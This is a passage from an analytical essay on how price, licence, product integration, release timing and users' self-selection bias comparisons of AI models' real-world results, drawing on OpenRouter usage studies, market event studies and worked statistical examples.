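Price may lower the slope instead. If higher-scoring models cost more and people send expensive models harder tasks, then $\delta$ is positive and $\gamma$ is negative. With several omitted factors the biases add up, so the observed slope is $\beta + \sum_k \gamma_k \delta_k$. In the example, suppose price contributes −2 for every 10 points of score. The slope with no adjustment is then $2 + 2 - 2 = 2$, which is correct only because the two biases cancel. Adding a control can therefore make the estimate worse. A researcher who adjusts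 for integration but has no data on price will get 0, provided that price and integration are unrelated among models with the same score.

### How price varies with score

Demirer and colleagues' data give a rough idea of $\delta$ for price. Across 152 models, each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 3.9 percent higher, so a model 10 points ahead cost roughly 48 percent more. But the index alone accounted for only 10 percent of the variation in log prices, and models with nearly the same score differed in price by up to a factor of 100. Much of this variation is due to the licence. At equal measured capability, open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones.

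The relation between score and price also depends on what the researchers hold fixed. The price difference associated with a 10-point difference in score fell from 48 to about 34 percent when they controlled for open weights, reasoning ability and the length of text a model can take in. It rose to about 68 percent when they also compared models of similar age from the same developer. The standard errors are large enough that some of this change may be due to chance, but the value of $\delta$ to put in the formula still depends on which models a study compares.

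These data contain no estimate of $\gamma$ because tokens measure how much people used a model, not how well it did their work. The study can show that price differs systematically between models, but not how much this distorts a comparison of results.

Usage shares are no substitute for results either. Despite their low price, open models did not take over the market in 2025. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open share of tokens was consistently below 30 percent, but their weekly series rises from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August and returns to 25 percent in December. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, who had access to OpenRouter's internal records, put the share at about a third in late 2025.

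Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low share. The benchmarks behind the index may miss real differences in capability. Or users may avoid open models because of privacy worries, weaker brands or poorer customer support, which could explain the low share even if the benchmarks are accurate. We can't determine which explanation is right from usage data alone.

### Price changes for one model

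Good models tend to be both expensive and popular, so comparing expensive models with cheap ones isn't enough to show how buyers respond to price. Economists call this problem price endogeneity. Demirer and colleagues deal with it by comparing companies that host the same open model. The weights are identical, so the model's capability can't explain why one host charges more than another.

Their outcome is the number of tokens each host processed for each model on each day (32,539 observations). They estimate the price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in tokens when the price rises by 1 percent. The estimate is −0.55 when they compare all models and hosts on the same day, and −1.08 when they compare only hosts of the same model. Their preferred estimate, which also removes lasting differences between hosts and anything that happens to a model on a given day, is −1.11 (standard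 error 0.22).

The change from −0.55 to −1.08 is omitted-variable bias in real data. Leaving out model quality moves the estimate about 0.53 closer to zero and hides roughly half of the response to price. Controlling for benchmark scores would remove the same bias if they measured quality completely, but the comparison within a model also accounts for differences in quality that the scores miss.

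This is the study's most credible source of evidence on price, but the researchers say they cannot fully eliminate endogeneity. OpenRouter lets customers leave the choice of host to its routing software, which takes price into account, so some of the measured response may come from the software rather than customers. Hosts can also run the same weights at lower numerical precision, or limit how much text the model can take in.

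Quality is not always constant within a model, because it can differ a great deal between hosts. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that, for the same model and task, prices differed by up to 8.8 times and accuracy by tens of percentage points on harder tasks. It also finds that price did not predict accuracy. In the formula, $\gamma$ is large but $\delta$ is close to zero, so differences in accuracy between hosts should add more noise than bias to the elasticity. The bigger limitation is that the elasticity comes only from open models, because hosts charge almost identical prices for closed ones, and Hua's two models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, are both closed.

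Lisk (2026) later estimated a smaller average elasticity, about −0.78, from 27 weeks of OpenRouter records. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because Lisk's products are broader than a single host's offer of a single model, and buyers can change hosts more easily than models. Lisk also estimates that price changes move buyers about 15 times more strongly within the open or the proprietary group than between the two groups. If so, relatively few buyers are undecided between an open and a proprietary model, which leaves little overlap for comparing the two groups.

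The 2026 journal version of the study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, again reports that open models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones, but its abstract no longer gives an elasticity.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Aider's coding benchmark, 72.9 percent to 60.4 percent. It also cost less, at $1.25 per million input tokens compared with $3 for Claude. Fradkin found that OpenRouter's customers still used Claude more. Claude was also more popular than Gemini inside Cline and Roo Code, the two coding applications with the most usage in his data.

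Fradkin considers the possibility that the benchmark is a poor guide to which model is better for real programming, but he also suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand or worked better with particular coding tools. Comparing the models within one application rules out the explanation that Claude's users had different software. However, the application's makers may still have written their instructions with Claude in mind, in which case Gemini might do worse in Cline than in a tool built for it.

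The comparison has other weaknesses. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter as a free experimental version and limited how much each developer could use, so low usage partly reflects rationing. Fradkin's data end on 11 April 2025, only weeks after that version appeared. Claude's 60.4 percent is its score without its "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro is a thinking model. Claude's score therefore doesn't measure the performance of the model for customers who switched that mode on.

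Even without these problems, the case would only show that buyers preferred Claude. Claude may have been better for their work, or they may have stuck with a familiar product that gave them worse results. To tell which, we would need to know how many tasks each model completed in the same application.

### Switching costs

Users may also stay with a model because switching is difficult. Taboga's examples are conversation histories that do not carry over, connections to company systems that need setting up again, and prompts tuned to one model. By one estimate, the best use of open models would save the AI industry about $25 billion a year, but MIT Sloan notes that the estimate leaves out switching costs, which differ greatly among users.

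*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures one such cost. When a conversation continues, the provider can keep the earlier text in a cache and charge little for reusing it. A new provider has no cache, so it charges the full rate for the whole history. The researchers sent identical histories to a current provider that had cached the text and to a new one that had not. The new provider charged 1,225 percent more for a history of 10,000 tokens and 2,529 percent more for one of 200,000 tokens.

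The new provider would have been 44 to 47 percent cheaper if the current provider had also lost its cache, so these figures do not mean that the new provider was expensive. Only two providers took part. The penalty applies to moving a conversation, so a user who starts a new task elsewhere doesn't pay it. This could bias a comparison after a release, because if people finish long projects on L and start new ones on H, L's results will come disproportionately from long, complicated work.

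Switching costs did not prevent a large shift in OpenRouter usage in 2026. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 62 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in a week of January 2026 and 23 percent in a week of July. Their share fell even though their weekly volume nearly tripled, because total volume grew almost eightfold. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies had sent more than 30 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46 percent. It also quotes an OpenRouter analyst who says the open Chinese models are 60 to 90 percent cheaper than their leading American rivals.

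Low prices can't alone explain the shift to open models, because the discount was already about 90 percent in 2025, when closed models still had most of the market. The quality of the open models, the kind of work people were doing or the software available for it may also have changed. Whatever the cause, an adjustment for licence estimated on 2025 data might not be right for 2026.

All these shares come from one marketplace, OpenRouter. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's tokens and says that it probably over-represents developers and other sophisticated users. Such users can usually change models by editing a line of code. Switching is presumably harder for an office worker whose employer has bought one assistant for everybody.

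### What adjustment can do with few models

Measuring price, licence and integration and including them in the regression often fails to fix omitted-variable bias when there are few models. Comparing two models gives one difference in results and at least four differences that might explain it (score, price, licence and integration), and no statistical method can separate their effects. With three models, a regression on score and integration has three coefficients, counting the intercept, so it normally fits the three results perfectly whether or not it is correct.

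Having more models helps only if some of them combine a high score with little integration, or a low score with a lot. The variance of the estimated slope is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(1 - R^2)\sum_j (s_j - \bar s)^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $u_j$ and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that the other factors predict. If price, licence and integration together predict 90 percent of it, the variance is ten times what it would be if they predicted none. The researcher would need about ten times as many models to get the same precision.

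Price is also hard to measure. List prices are per token, but models differ in how many tokens they need for a task. Taboga gives the cost of running one full set of benchmarks on several models from summer 2026:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
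| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |

Grok 4.5 has higher list prices than GLM-5.2 but cost less to run. If users choose tasks according to what a finished job costs, controlling for the list price removes only part of the bias from price.

Controlling for price may also remove some of what the researcher wants to measure. Developers charge more for models they know to be good, including in ways that benchmarks miss. If two models have the same price, the one with the lower score therefore probably has some other advantage, or people would not buy it. Comparing models at equal prices would then make the score look less useful than it is. Controlling for integration creates a similar problem when the maker of a coding tool picks the model that performed best in its own tests.

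Comparing models that share a package is often better than adjusting for the differences between packages. Successive models from one developer are the best candidates. According to Demirer and colleagues, most closed models keep their launch price while on sale, and new versions often launch at about the same price as the old ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, cost nearly the same. They also had the same kind of licence, and many applications offered both. A researcher could collect many such pairs from several developers and regress the difference in results within each pair on the difference in scores, which removes anything the two models share. However, the score gaps within pairs will tend to be smaller, and the two models will have come out at different times.

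Models from the same company can still differ in price, licence or product integration. Fable 5's list price, for instance, is twice that of Opus 4.8. If programmers therefore kept Fable 5 for harder changes, that might partly explain why pull requests naming Opus 4.8 were merged more often in Hua's pooled data. The suspension comparison is less affected by this because it counts all of a programmer's pull requests, whichever model she used for each.

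When no such pairs exist, a researcher can still use the formula to work out a range for the true slope. If the observed slope is 4, as in the earlier example, and nobody has measured integration but experts agree that its contribution, $\gamma\delta$, lies between 0 and 3, then the true slope is between 1 and 4. Integration would explain the whole slope only if $\gamma\delta$ were 4. If models scoring 10 points higher have half a unit more integration, each unit would then have to add 8 percentage points.

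## Can release dates separate the model from other events?

Researchers can follow the same users before and after a release instead of comparing two models sold in different packages. This removes the effect of anything that stays the same across the date, such as the licence or the editor people work in. Other changes around the date still distort the comparison, and a launch usually brings several.

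### Two designs built on a date

An interrupted time series analysis tracks an outcome at regular intervals, fits the trend from before an event, and extends that trend to estimate what would have happened without the event. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, the paper estimates that the ban lowered admissions by 11 percent (interval 7.5 to 13.6).

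Let $T_0$ be the release date and let $X_t$ be 0 before it and 1 after it. The standard model is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (t - T_0) X_t + e_t,$$

where $\beta_1$ is the trend before the release, $\beta_2$ the immediate jump and $\beta_3$ the change in the trend afterwards. The tutorial originally had $t X_t$ in place of $(t - T_0) X_t$. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020), in *Corrigendum to*, replaced it because it could lead readers to misinterpret the estimates. With the old term, the coefficient on $X_t$ is $\beta_2 - \beta_3 T_0$. Suppose a release in month 24 raises task completion by 3 points at once and by another 0.5 points every month. The old equation then gives a coefficient of $3 - 0.5 \times 24 = -9$, and a careless reader would conclude that the new model did harm.

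A regression discontinuity in time uses only the jump at the date itself:

$$\text{jump} = \lim_{t \downarrow T_0} E[Y_t] - \lim_{t \uparrow T_0} E[Y_t].$$

Both designs assume that results with the old model, L, would not have jumped at $T_0$:

$$\lim_{t \uparrow T_0} E[Y_t(L)] = \lim_{t \downarrow T_0} E[Y_t(L)].$$

If other events on the release date shift results by $J$, both designs estimate the model's immediate effect plus $J$. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove $J$. The interrupted time series also assumes that the old trend would have continued for as long as the study runs.

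A short window around a release leaves less time for other events. Diebold (2017) writes that attributing a break to an event is comparatively easy when the data allow narrow windows, as with high-frequency asset prices. With wide windows, researchers have to model the periods before and after well enough to rule out other causes, which he calls "very challenging, but not hopeless". Studies of AI in use often need wide windows because the work takes time. A programmer may start a change with L on Monday and finish it with H on Thursday, so the days closest to the release mix the two.

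### Publicity and the calendar

Companies advertise new models and journalists write about them, so publicity often begins on the same day as access. Suppose a writing tool gets a new model and a large advertising campaign at once, and its weekly use rises from 100 to 130. A second product from the same company gets the same advertising but no new model, and its use rises from 100 to 118. Subtracting the second rise from the first leaves 12.

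Let $m$ be the effect of the model, $a$ the effect of the campaign on the first product and $b$ its effect on the second. Then $m + a = 30$ and $b = 18$, so

$$m = 12 + (b - a).$$

The model's effect is 12 only if the campaign works equally well on both products. Advertising might work better for the writing tool because there is something new to announce, and if the campaign added 27 there, the model added only 3. If the tool was already so well known that the campaign added only 12, the model added 18. Press coverage is harder to remove this way than advertising, because journalists write about the product with the new model and largely ignore the other one.

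Publicity can also change average results without any change in the model. If 1,000 existing users complete 70 percent of their tasks and a campaign brings in 300 novices who complete 50 percent of theirs, the average falls to about 65 percent. Following only the existing users avoids this problem. But if the outcome is a satisfaction rating, those users may still rate answers more highly because they have heard that the new model is excellent or because they trust the brand.

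Seasonal demand creates a similar jump. Students presumably use chatbots less in the summer, so a model released in early September may seem to increase use because term has started. When Lopez Bernal and colleagues adjusted the Italian data for the time of year, the estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 7 and 16 percent. They had several years of data to estimate the seasonal pattern. A study of one AI model may have only a few months of data before the next release. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, followed Fable 5 within three months.

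### Early and late reactions

Anticipation of a release can by itself produce a jump in use. Suppose a team normally does 100 units of work a week with its AI model. In the week before a release, it puts off 10 units to wait for the new model, then does them the week after. Use goes from 90 to 110, an apparent gain of 20, although the release only moved work from one week to the next. A preview causes the opposite error, because customers who already have the new model raise the results in the "before" period and make the jump look smaller.

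Researchers can leave out the days around the release, or start the "after" period at the announcement. But leaving out days lengthens the gap between the results being compared, which gives other events more time to occur. Starting at the announcement counts people as treated before they can use the model.

Other reactions come late. Users may need weeks to rewrite their instructions or learn which tasks the new model does well. If H lowers a team's completion rate by 2 points in the first week and raises it by 5 points after two months, a regression discontinuity in time will estimate an effect of −2 points. That is correct for the first week, but it would mislead an employer deciding whether to keep H.

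Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what kind of change to look for, such as an immediate jump, a gradual change in the trend, a delayed change or a temporary effect. Researchers who choose the pattern after looking at the outcome are more likely to mistake random movement for an effect.

### The market reaction to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Event studies of share prices can use very short windows, but the researcher still has to decide when they start. Taboga compares the market reactions to two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. He measures price changes from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last.

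| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Event window | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
| Other news in the window | Earnings season | Earnings season, repricing of semiconductor shares, re-escalation of the US–Iran war |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI | No figure | −35.1% |
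| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |

The market reacted to K3 almost immediately. After R1, prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. A window of two days on either side of R1's release would have missed Nvidia's 17 percent fall. Taboga chose his windows using market commentary on when the reactions occurred, and he calls their exact boundaries somewhat arbitrary. These windows capture a delayed reaction, but the price movements helped determine them. A large fall with another cause could have attracted the same commentary.

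Taboga describes the returns as unadjusted and "not estimates of causal effects". He adds that they generally cannot serve even as upper bounds, because other news may have offset a release's effect as well as added to it. For instance, if K3 lowered Nvidia's return by 6 percentage points and good earnings news raised it by 1.4, the result would be the 4.6 percent fall in the table.

The differences between companies' losses are more informative than the falls in the indices. The losses after R1 were concentrated among suppliers of computing power, while the largest losses after K3 were at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which also sold Chinese models close to the frontier. Tencent, a diversified company with its own AI laboratory, lost only 1.3 percent. News about the war or semiconductors can't easily explain why Zhipu fell so much further than Tencent, so K3 probably accounts for at least part of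 the gap. Taboga regards this as an interpretation and does not claim to have shown it.

Even an unconfounded estimate would have measured investors' expectations, not how well either model did its users' work. According to market commentary, investors reacted to R1 partly because DeepSeek said it had trained the model very cheaply, so the release date marks news about costs as well as a new model.

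### Model releases and online reviews

Unrelated events are more likely to average out when a study uses several release dates. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) uses ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI released a model, cut a price or did both. Businesses could use AI to write fake reviews, so the paper examines whether better or cheaper models change the reviews on Trustpilot, where customers rate companies.

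The researchers compared about 2.8 million reviews from the seven days before and the seven days after each date, leaving out the day itself. The control group was verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience. Unverified reviews are easier to fake, so they should respond more to a change in AI. The researchers calculated a difference-in-differences estimate, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes common to each calendar week.

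After the ten dates, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones (the overall mean was 3.76). The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The effect was largest three to five days after the event. The tests detected no difference between the two groups' rating trends during the week before. Separate analyses by type of date showed clear effects only for the four that brought a new model without a separate price cut.

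Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies use new models to attack competitors. Their data do not show who wrote any review or whether AI was involved, so their argument depends heavily on the release dates.

OpenAI is unlikely to schedule its launches around events on Trustpilot, which makes the timing more credible than in many studies of AI releases. The researchers acknowledge that some people may learn of a release a day or two early, but consider it unlikely that anyone would change how they review before the new model was available. Someone might still hold back a batch of fake reviews until the model is released. However, ratings moved in parallel before the releases, which is evidence against this happening on a large scale.

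The design also requires that nothing else affected unverified reviews differently from verified ones during each fortnight. One of the four model releases came on 18 December 2024, so the study compares 11–17 December with 19–25 December. If customers whose Christmas parcels arrive late tend to complain in unverified reviews, ratings would fall even if AI had no effect. Christmas cannot explain the whole result, because significant changes also followed the releases of May, July and September 2024.

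A change in Trustpilot's moderation is a more serious alternative explanation. The site removes about 6 percent of reviews as fake, and a change in its filter could alter the mix of unverified reviews that remain. Lerman and colleagues think this is less likely because the effects were short and appeared mainly among companies with the fewest and the most reviews. This evidence makes a uniform change in the filter less plausible, but a filter that reacts to sudden bursts of reviews could produce a similar pattern.

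The uncertainty is also probably larger than the published standard errors imply. They are calculated as if companies were independent, but a news story or a new filter can affect reviews of thousands of companies on the same day. The main regression has 748,513 observations but only ten dates, and the clearest result comes from four of them. Repeating the analysis on dates without a release would better show how often such changes occur by chance.

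The study also does not cleanly separate capability from price. Lerman and colleagues conclude that capability matters more, because price cuts alone had little effect. But the models on their list of releases were cheaper or more efficient as well as new. GPT-4o mini, for example, cost 97 percent less per input token than GPT-4o did at its launch two months earlier. Such a release changes both what people can afford and what the best available model can do.

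### How developers choose release dates

The review study needs OpenAI's release dates to be unrelated to what happens on Trustpilot. A study that compares AI models needs something harder to meet, which is that a developer's release dates are unrelated to everything else that affects results with its models, including what rival developers do.

A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Google released several models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Taboga reports speculation that American developers hold back finished models so they can respond to a competitor. He finds the sequence consistent with this but says no public evidence confirms it. If it is true, a before-after comparison for Opus 5 will systematically include the effects of K3, and adding more releases timed this way will not average out the effects of competitors' models.

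A developer might also release a model because its current one is losing users. Suppose that use of L has fallen from 100 to 90 during a rival's launch and would have recovered to 96 anyway once the excitement passed. If the developer releases H at the low point and use rises to 98, the before-after comparison gives an effect of 8, though H raised use by only 2.

Test results can also change a model's release date. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could reach the company's "critical" threshold. The model's capability therefore helped determine when people could use it. Such a delay also gives the developer time to change safeguards, so the released model may have different restrictions than it would have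 had on the original date.

### Four models in three days

Four developers released models within three days in early September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Amazon's cloud service, AWS (2026), offered it the same day. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also came out in those three days, although Muse Spark's exact date is less certain. On 3 September, Willison (2026) quoted the testing company Artificial Analysis, which described Muse Spark as "newly released".

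Suppose a researcher has records of how many tasks a company's staff complete with AI, and wants to estimate the effect of each release. She gives each model a variable that is 0 before its release and 1 afterwards. In weekly data, the four variables are identical, so the regression can estimate only the sum of the four effects. In daily data, the variables for Fable 5.1 and Astra differ only on 1 and 2 September, so the regression can separate their effects only by using those two days, when few people can have had much practice with Fable 5.1. Extending the study to a full week after Astra's release would include Labor Day, a US public holiday, on 7 September. Case studies of single releases, such as Fradkin's, have the same problem whenever there is another launch at about the same time.

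Isolated releases would have helped only partly, because Anthropic and OpenAI changed more than their models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept Fable 5.1's base price the same as Fable 5's but cut the price of reading cached text by 75 percent. It also introduced new safeguards for business customers. Anthropic's announcement, quoted by 9to5Mac, puts the savings at up to about 45 percent for work the model does with considerable independence. If customers spent those savings on longer runs, they might complete more tasks even if Fable 5.1 were no better than Fable 5.

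When OpenAI released Astra, it also updated Codex, its coding product, to make the model faster at operating a computer. OpenAI attributes a 1.9-fold gain in speed to the update and the model's efficiency together. A customer who saw that gain in September could not tell from the release date how much of it came from Astra.

The date of a release can be ambiguous. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model would go to "a limited set of organizations" first and reach other paying users over the following days. A study that counts everyone as treated from 3 September includes many people who did not yet have access, which pulls the estimated effect toward zero. Anthropic announced a launch, a suspension and a redeployment of Fable 5, so a researcher has to decide whether the "after" period starts with the launch or the redeployment.

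Some of these changes affected only some users. Anthropic cut the price of cache reads only for customers who pay by the token, so ordinary subscribers got Fable 5.1 without that saving. A researcher could exclude the price cut from the estimate by studying only subscribers. But subscribers may do different work from customers who pay by the token, and both groups could turn to Astra within days. The next version's release date would not have isolated the model's effect either, because prices changed too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists input tokens at $8 per million and output tokens at $40, a fifth below the prices for Fable 5.1.

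## How does users' choice of model bias the comparison?

Even if nothing else happened on the day H came out, such as an advertising campaign, a price cut or a rival launch, comparing H with L could still mislead, because people decide whether to move to H and which work to give it. If those decisions depend on anything that also affects results, such as skill or the difficulty of the task, this self-selection means that H and L are doing different work for different people.

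### Choosing a model for its expected gain

In 1951, the economist A. D. Roy described a village where each person could hunt or fish and chose whichever paid better. The hunters' average income in such a village does not tell us what the fishers would earn by hunting, because the fishers are the people who expected to be worse at it. Economists now call this the Roy model. Applied to AI, it means that person $i$ picks H for a task when

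$$E_i[Y_i(H) - Y_i(L)] > c_i,$$

where the left side is the gain she expects from H and $c_i$ is the extra cost of H to her, in money, waiting time or trouble. Skill and task difficulty change the expected gain, and a tight budget raises the cost.

The observed gap between H's and L's average results then has two parts:

$$E[Y \mid Z = H] - E[Y \mid Z = L] = E[Y(H) - Y(L) \mid Z = H] + \big(E[Y(L) \mid Z = H] - E[Y(L) \mid Z = L]\big).$$

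The first term is the effect of H on the work people gave to H. The bracketed term is selection bias, the gap that would exist even if L had done all the work.

Suppose half of a company's programmers maintain an old, complicated system. They would complete 70 percent of their tasks with L and 80 percent with H. The other half build simple websites and would complete 80 percent with either model. H costs more, so only the programmers on the old system choose it. The observed completion rate is therefore 80 percent for both models. This gap of zero combines a gain of 10 points for the programmers who chose H with a selection bias of −10 points. The average gain across all programmers, if everyone used H instead of L, would be 5 points. The selection bias could also be positive, for instance if the most skilled programmers chose H.

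METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this kind of selection in an experiment (METR, 2026). Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have deterred some of them.

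METR estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI among ten developers from an earlier study (interval for the change in time −38 to +9 percent) and 4 percent less among 47 new recruits (−15 to +9 percent). It thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the tasks and people missing from the study were the ones with most to gain from AI. Randomising did not remove this bias, since the developers had already chosen which tasks to submit. However, METR compared AI with no AI, and people presumably go to less trouble to use the better of two good models than to get AI at all.

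### How early adopters differ

People who adopt a model first tend to do different work and have different skills from those who adopt it later. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed a sample of Claude conversations from one week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and their conversations were about 5 points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude.

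Part of that gap comes from what people ask for. The gap was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country. Anthropic suggests that the rest may arise because early users were more capable to begin with, because they learned from practice, or because less successful users left, since the data do not include people who signed up and then stopped. A researcher needs to know which explanation is right, because prior skill is a confounder, whereas skill gained by using Claude is partly an effect of having access to it.

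Aubakirova and colleagues find that, for some models, the earliest users on OpenRouter also stayed the longest. About 40 percent of those who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in their fifth month, a much higher share than among later users. They suggest that these early users had problems the new model was the first to solve. If so, a model's average benefit to its users will fall as people with less to gain start using it, even if the model does not change. Hua's treated group were all early adopters, so even a perfect estimate for them might not apply to an ordinary programmer.

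A promotion can quickly change who uses a model. Programming often made up more than 80 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter customers sent to xAI's models in 2025. In late November the mix broadened to include more role-play and academic work, around when some consumer applications began offering an xAI model for free. Results averaged before and after that date would describe different groups of people.

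### A better model with a lower success rate

Self-selection can even reverse the order of two models. Suppose H is better than L at both easy and hard tasks, but people give H most of the hard ones:

| | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Share of tasks that are hard | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 95% | 60% | 70% | 70.5% |
| L | 90% | 50% | 20% | 82% |

H's overall rate is $0.3 \times 95 + 0.7 \times 60 = 70.5$ percent and L's is $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 50 = 82$ percent, so H appears 11.5 points worse. If each model had received equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, H would have completed 77.5 percent and L 70 percent, putting H ahead by 7.5 points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

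With H's mix of tasks, L would have completed $0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 50 = 62$ percent. In the earlier formula, the effect of H on its own tasks is therefore $70.5 - 62 = 8.5$ points and the selection bias is $62 - 82 = -20$ points, which add up to the difference of $-11.5$ points.

### Evidence that task mix differs by model

People match models to the difficulty of their work. In a small interview study, *One Is Not Enough* (2026), three participants described doing this, including one who sent trivial daily questions to a fast, cheap version of Gemini to save money. Anthropic's data show the same pattern on a larger scale. Paying users chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55 percent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 percent of educational ones. For every extra $10 an hour that a task's usual occupation pays, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points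 in the chat product and by 2.8 points among developers who call the models from their own software. Wages are only a rough measure of difficulty, but this pattern suggests that comparing Opus with a cheaper Claude model would also mean comparing harder work with easier work.

In Demirer and colleagues' OpenRouter data, people used much higher-scoring models for programming than for translation. The average scores of the models they used for science and trivia fell in between, at 47 and 37. Differences between companies' models are larger still. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming and technology accounted for over 80 percent of the tokens sent to Anthropic's models, whereas role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. Their task labels come from about 0.25 percent of prompts, from customers who agreed to share data, so the exact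 shares are uncertain. Even so, anyone comparing the overall success rates of these two developers' models would mostly be comparing computer code with conversation.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares the tasks and acceptance rates of pull requests from several coding agents, which combine a model with software for editing and running code. Fixes made up 41.6 percent of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5 percent of Claude Code's. Projects accepted 82 percent of documentation changes but 66 percent of fixes, so an agent that mostly wrote documentation would look better than an equally good one that mostly fixed bugs. The ranking also depended on the task. Devin had a lower overall acceptance rate than OpenAI's Codex but a higher one for changes to tests, at 64.7 percent compared with 59.6 percent.

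Differences in the mix of tasks can't easily explain every gap between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 83 percent for Codex and 45 percent for Copilot, with Copilot behind on most types of task. Who submits the change may also matter. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes to slow code, found that the person running Codex, Cursor or Claude Code can usually merge the change themselves, and that those fixes fare about as well as a maintainer's own work. Copilot, Devin and Jules submit through a bot account, and their acceptance rises with the project's track record with that agent. Some of Codex's lead over Copilot may therefore reflect who controlled the pull request rather than the quality of the code.

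### Reweighting, overlap and unrecorded difficulty

If the records include difficulty, a researcher can calculate H's lead for each kind of task $x$ and average the leads using a common set of weights:

$$\hat\tau = \sum_x p(x)\,\big[\bar Y_H(x) - \bar Y_L(x)\big],$$

where $\bar Y_H(x)$ and $\bar Y_L(x)$ are the two models' average results on that kind of task and the weights $p(x)$ add up to 1. In the example, H leads by 5 points on easy tasks and 10 on hard ones. Equal weights give 7.5 points. With the mix that H's users bring, the lead is 8.5 points, which is what they would lose by going back to L. With the mix that L's users bring, it is 6 points, which is what they would gain by moving to H. All three figures are correct, but they answer different questions, so a study has to choose its weights to suit the decision at hand.

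Reweighting depends on overlap, meaning that both models need enough tasks at each level of difficulty. Suppose L's users had brought only ten hard tasks and L had completed five. One more success would raise L's rate on hard tasks from 50 to 60 percent and eliminate H's lead on them. If L's users had brought no hard tasks, L's rate on them would be unknown. The researcher could drop hard tasks from the comparison, but the result would leave out the work on which H helps most.

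Overlap is often limited. Demirer and colleagues find that in any given month, more than half of the companies using Microsoft's Azure service used only one model. Most of the others gave over 90 percent of their usage to one model, which suggests that they were only trying out the rest. A comparison within one company may therefore rest on a few trial runs with its second model. On OpenRouter, translation usage was so concentrated that a single model must have handled roughly 80 to 90 percent of the tokens.

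Difficulty is harder to adjust for when it isn't recorded. Suppose the records show only whether a request was long or short, and that 80 percent of hard tasks and 20 percent of easy tasks come with long requests, which makes length a fairly good clue to difficulty. In the example, H would complete 63 percent of tasks with long requests and L would complete 70 percent. For short requests, H would complete 82 percent and L 88 percent. Giving long and short requests equal weight leaves H about 6 points behind. Adjusting for length removes less than a third of the error, because hard tasks still make up a larger share of H's tasks than of L's among both long and short requests.

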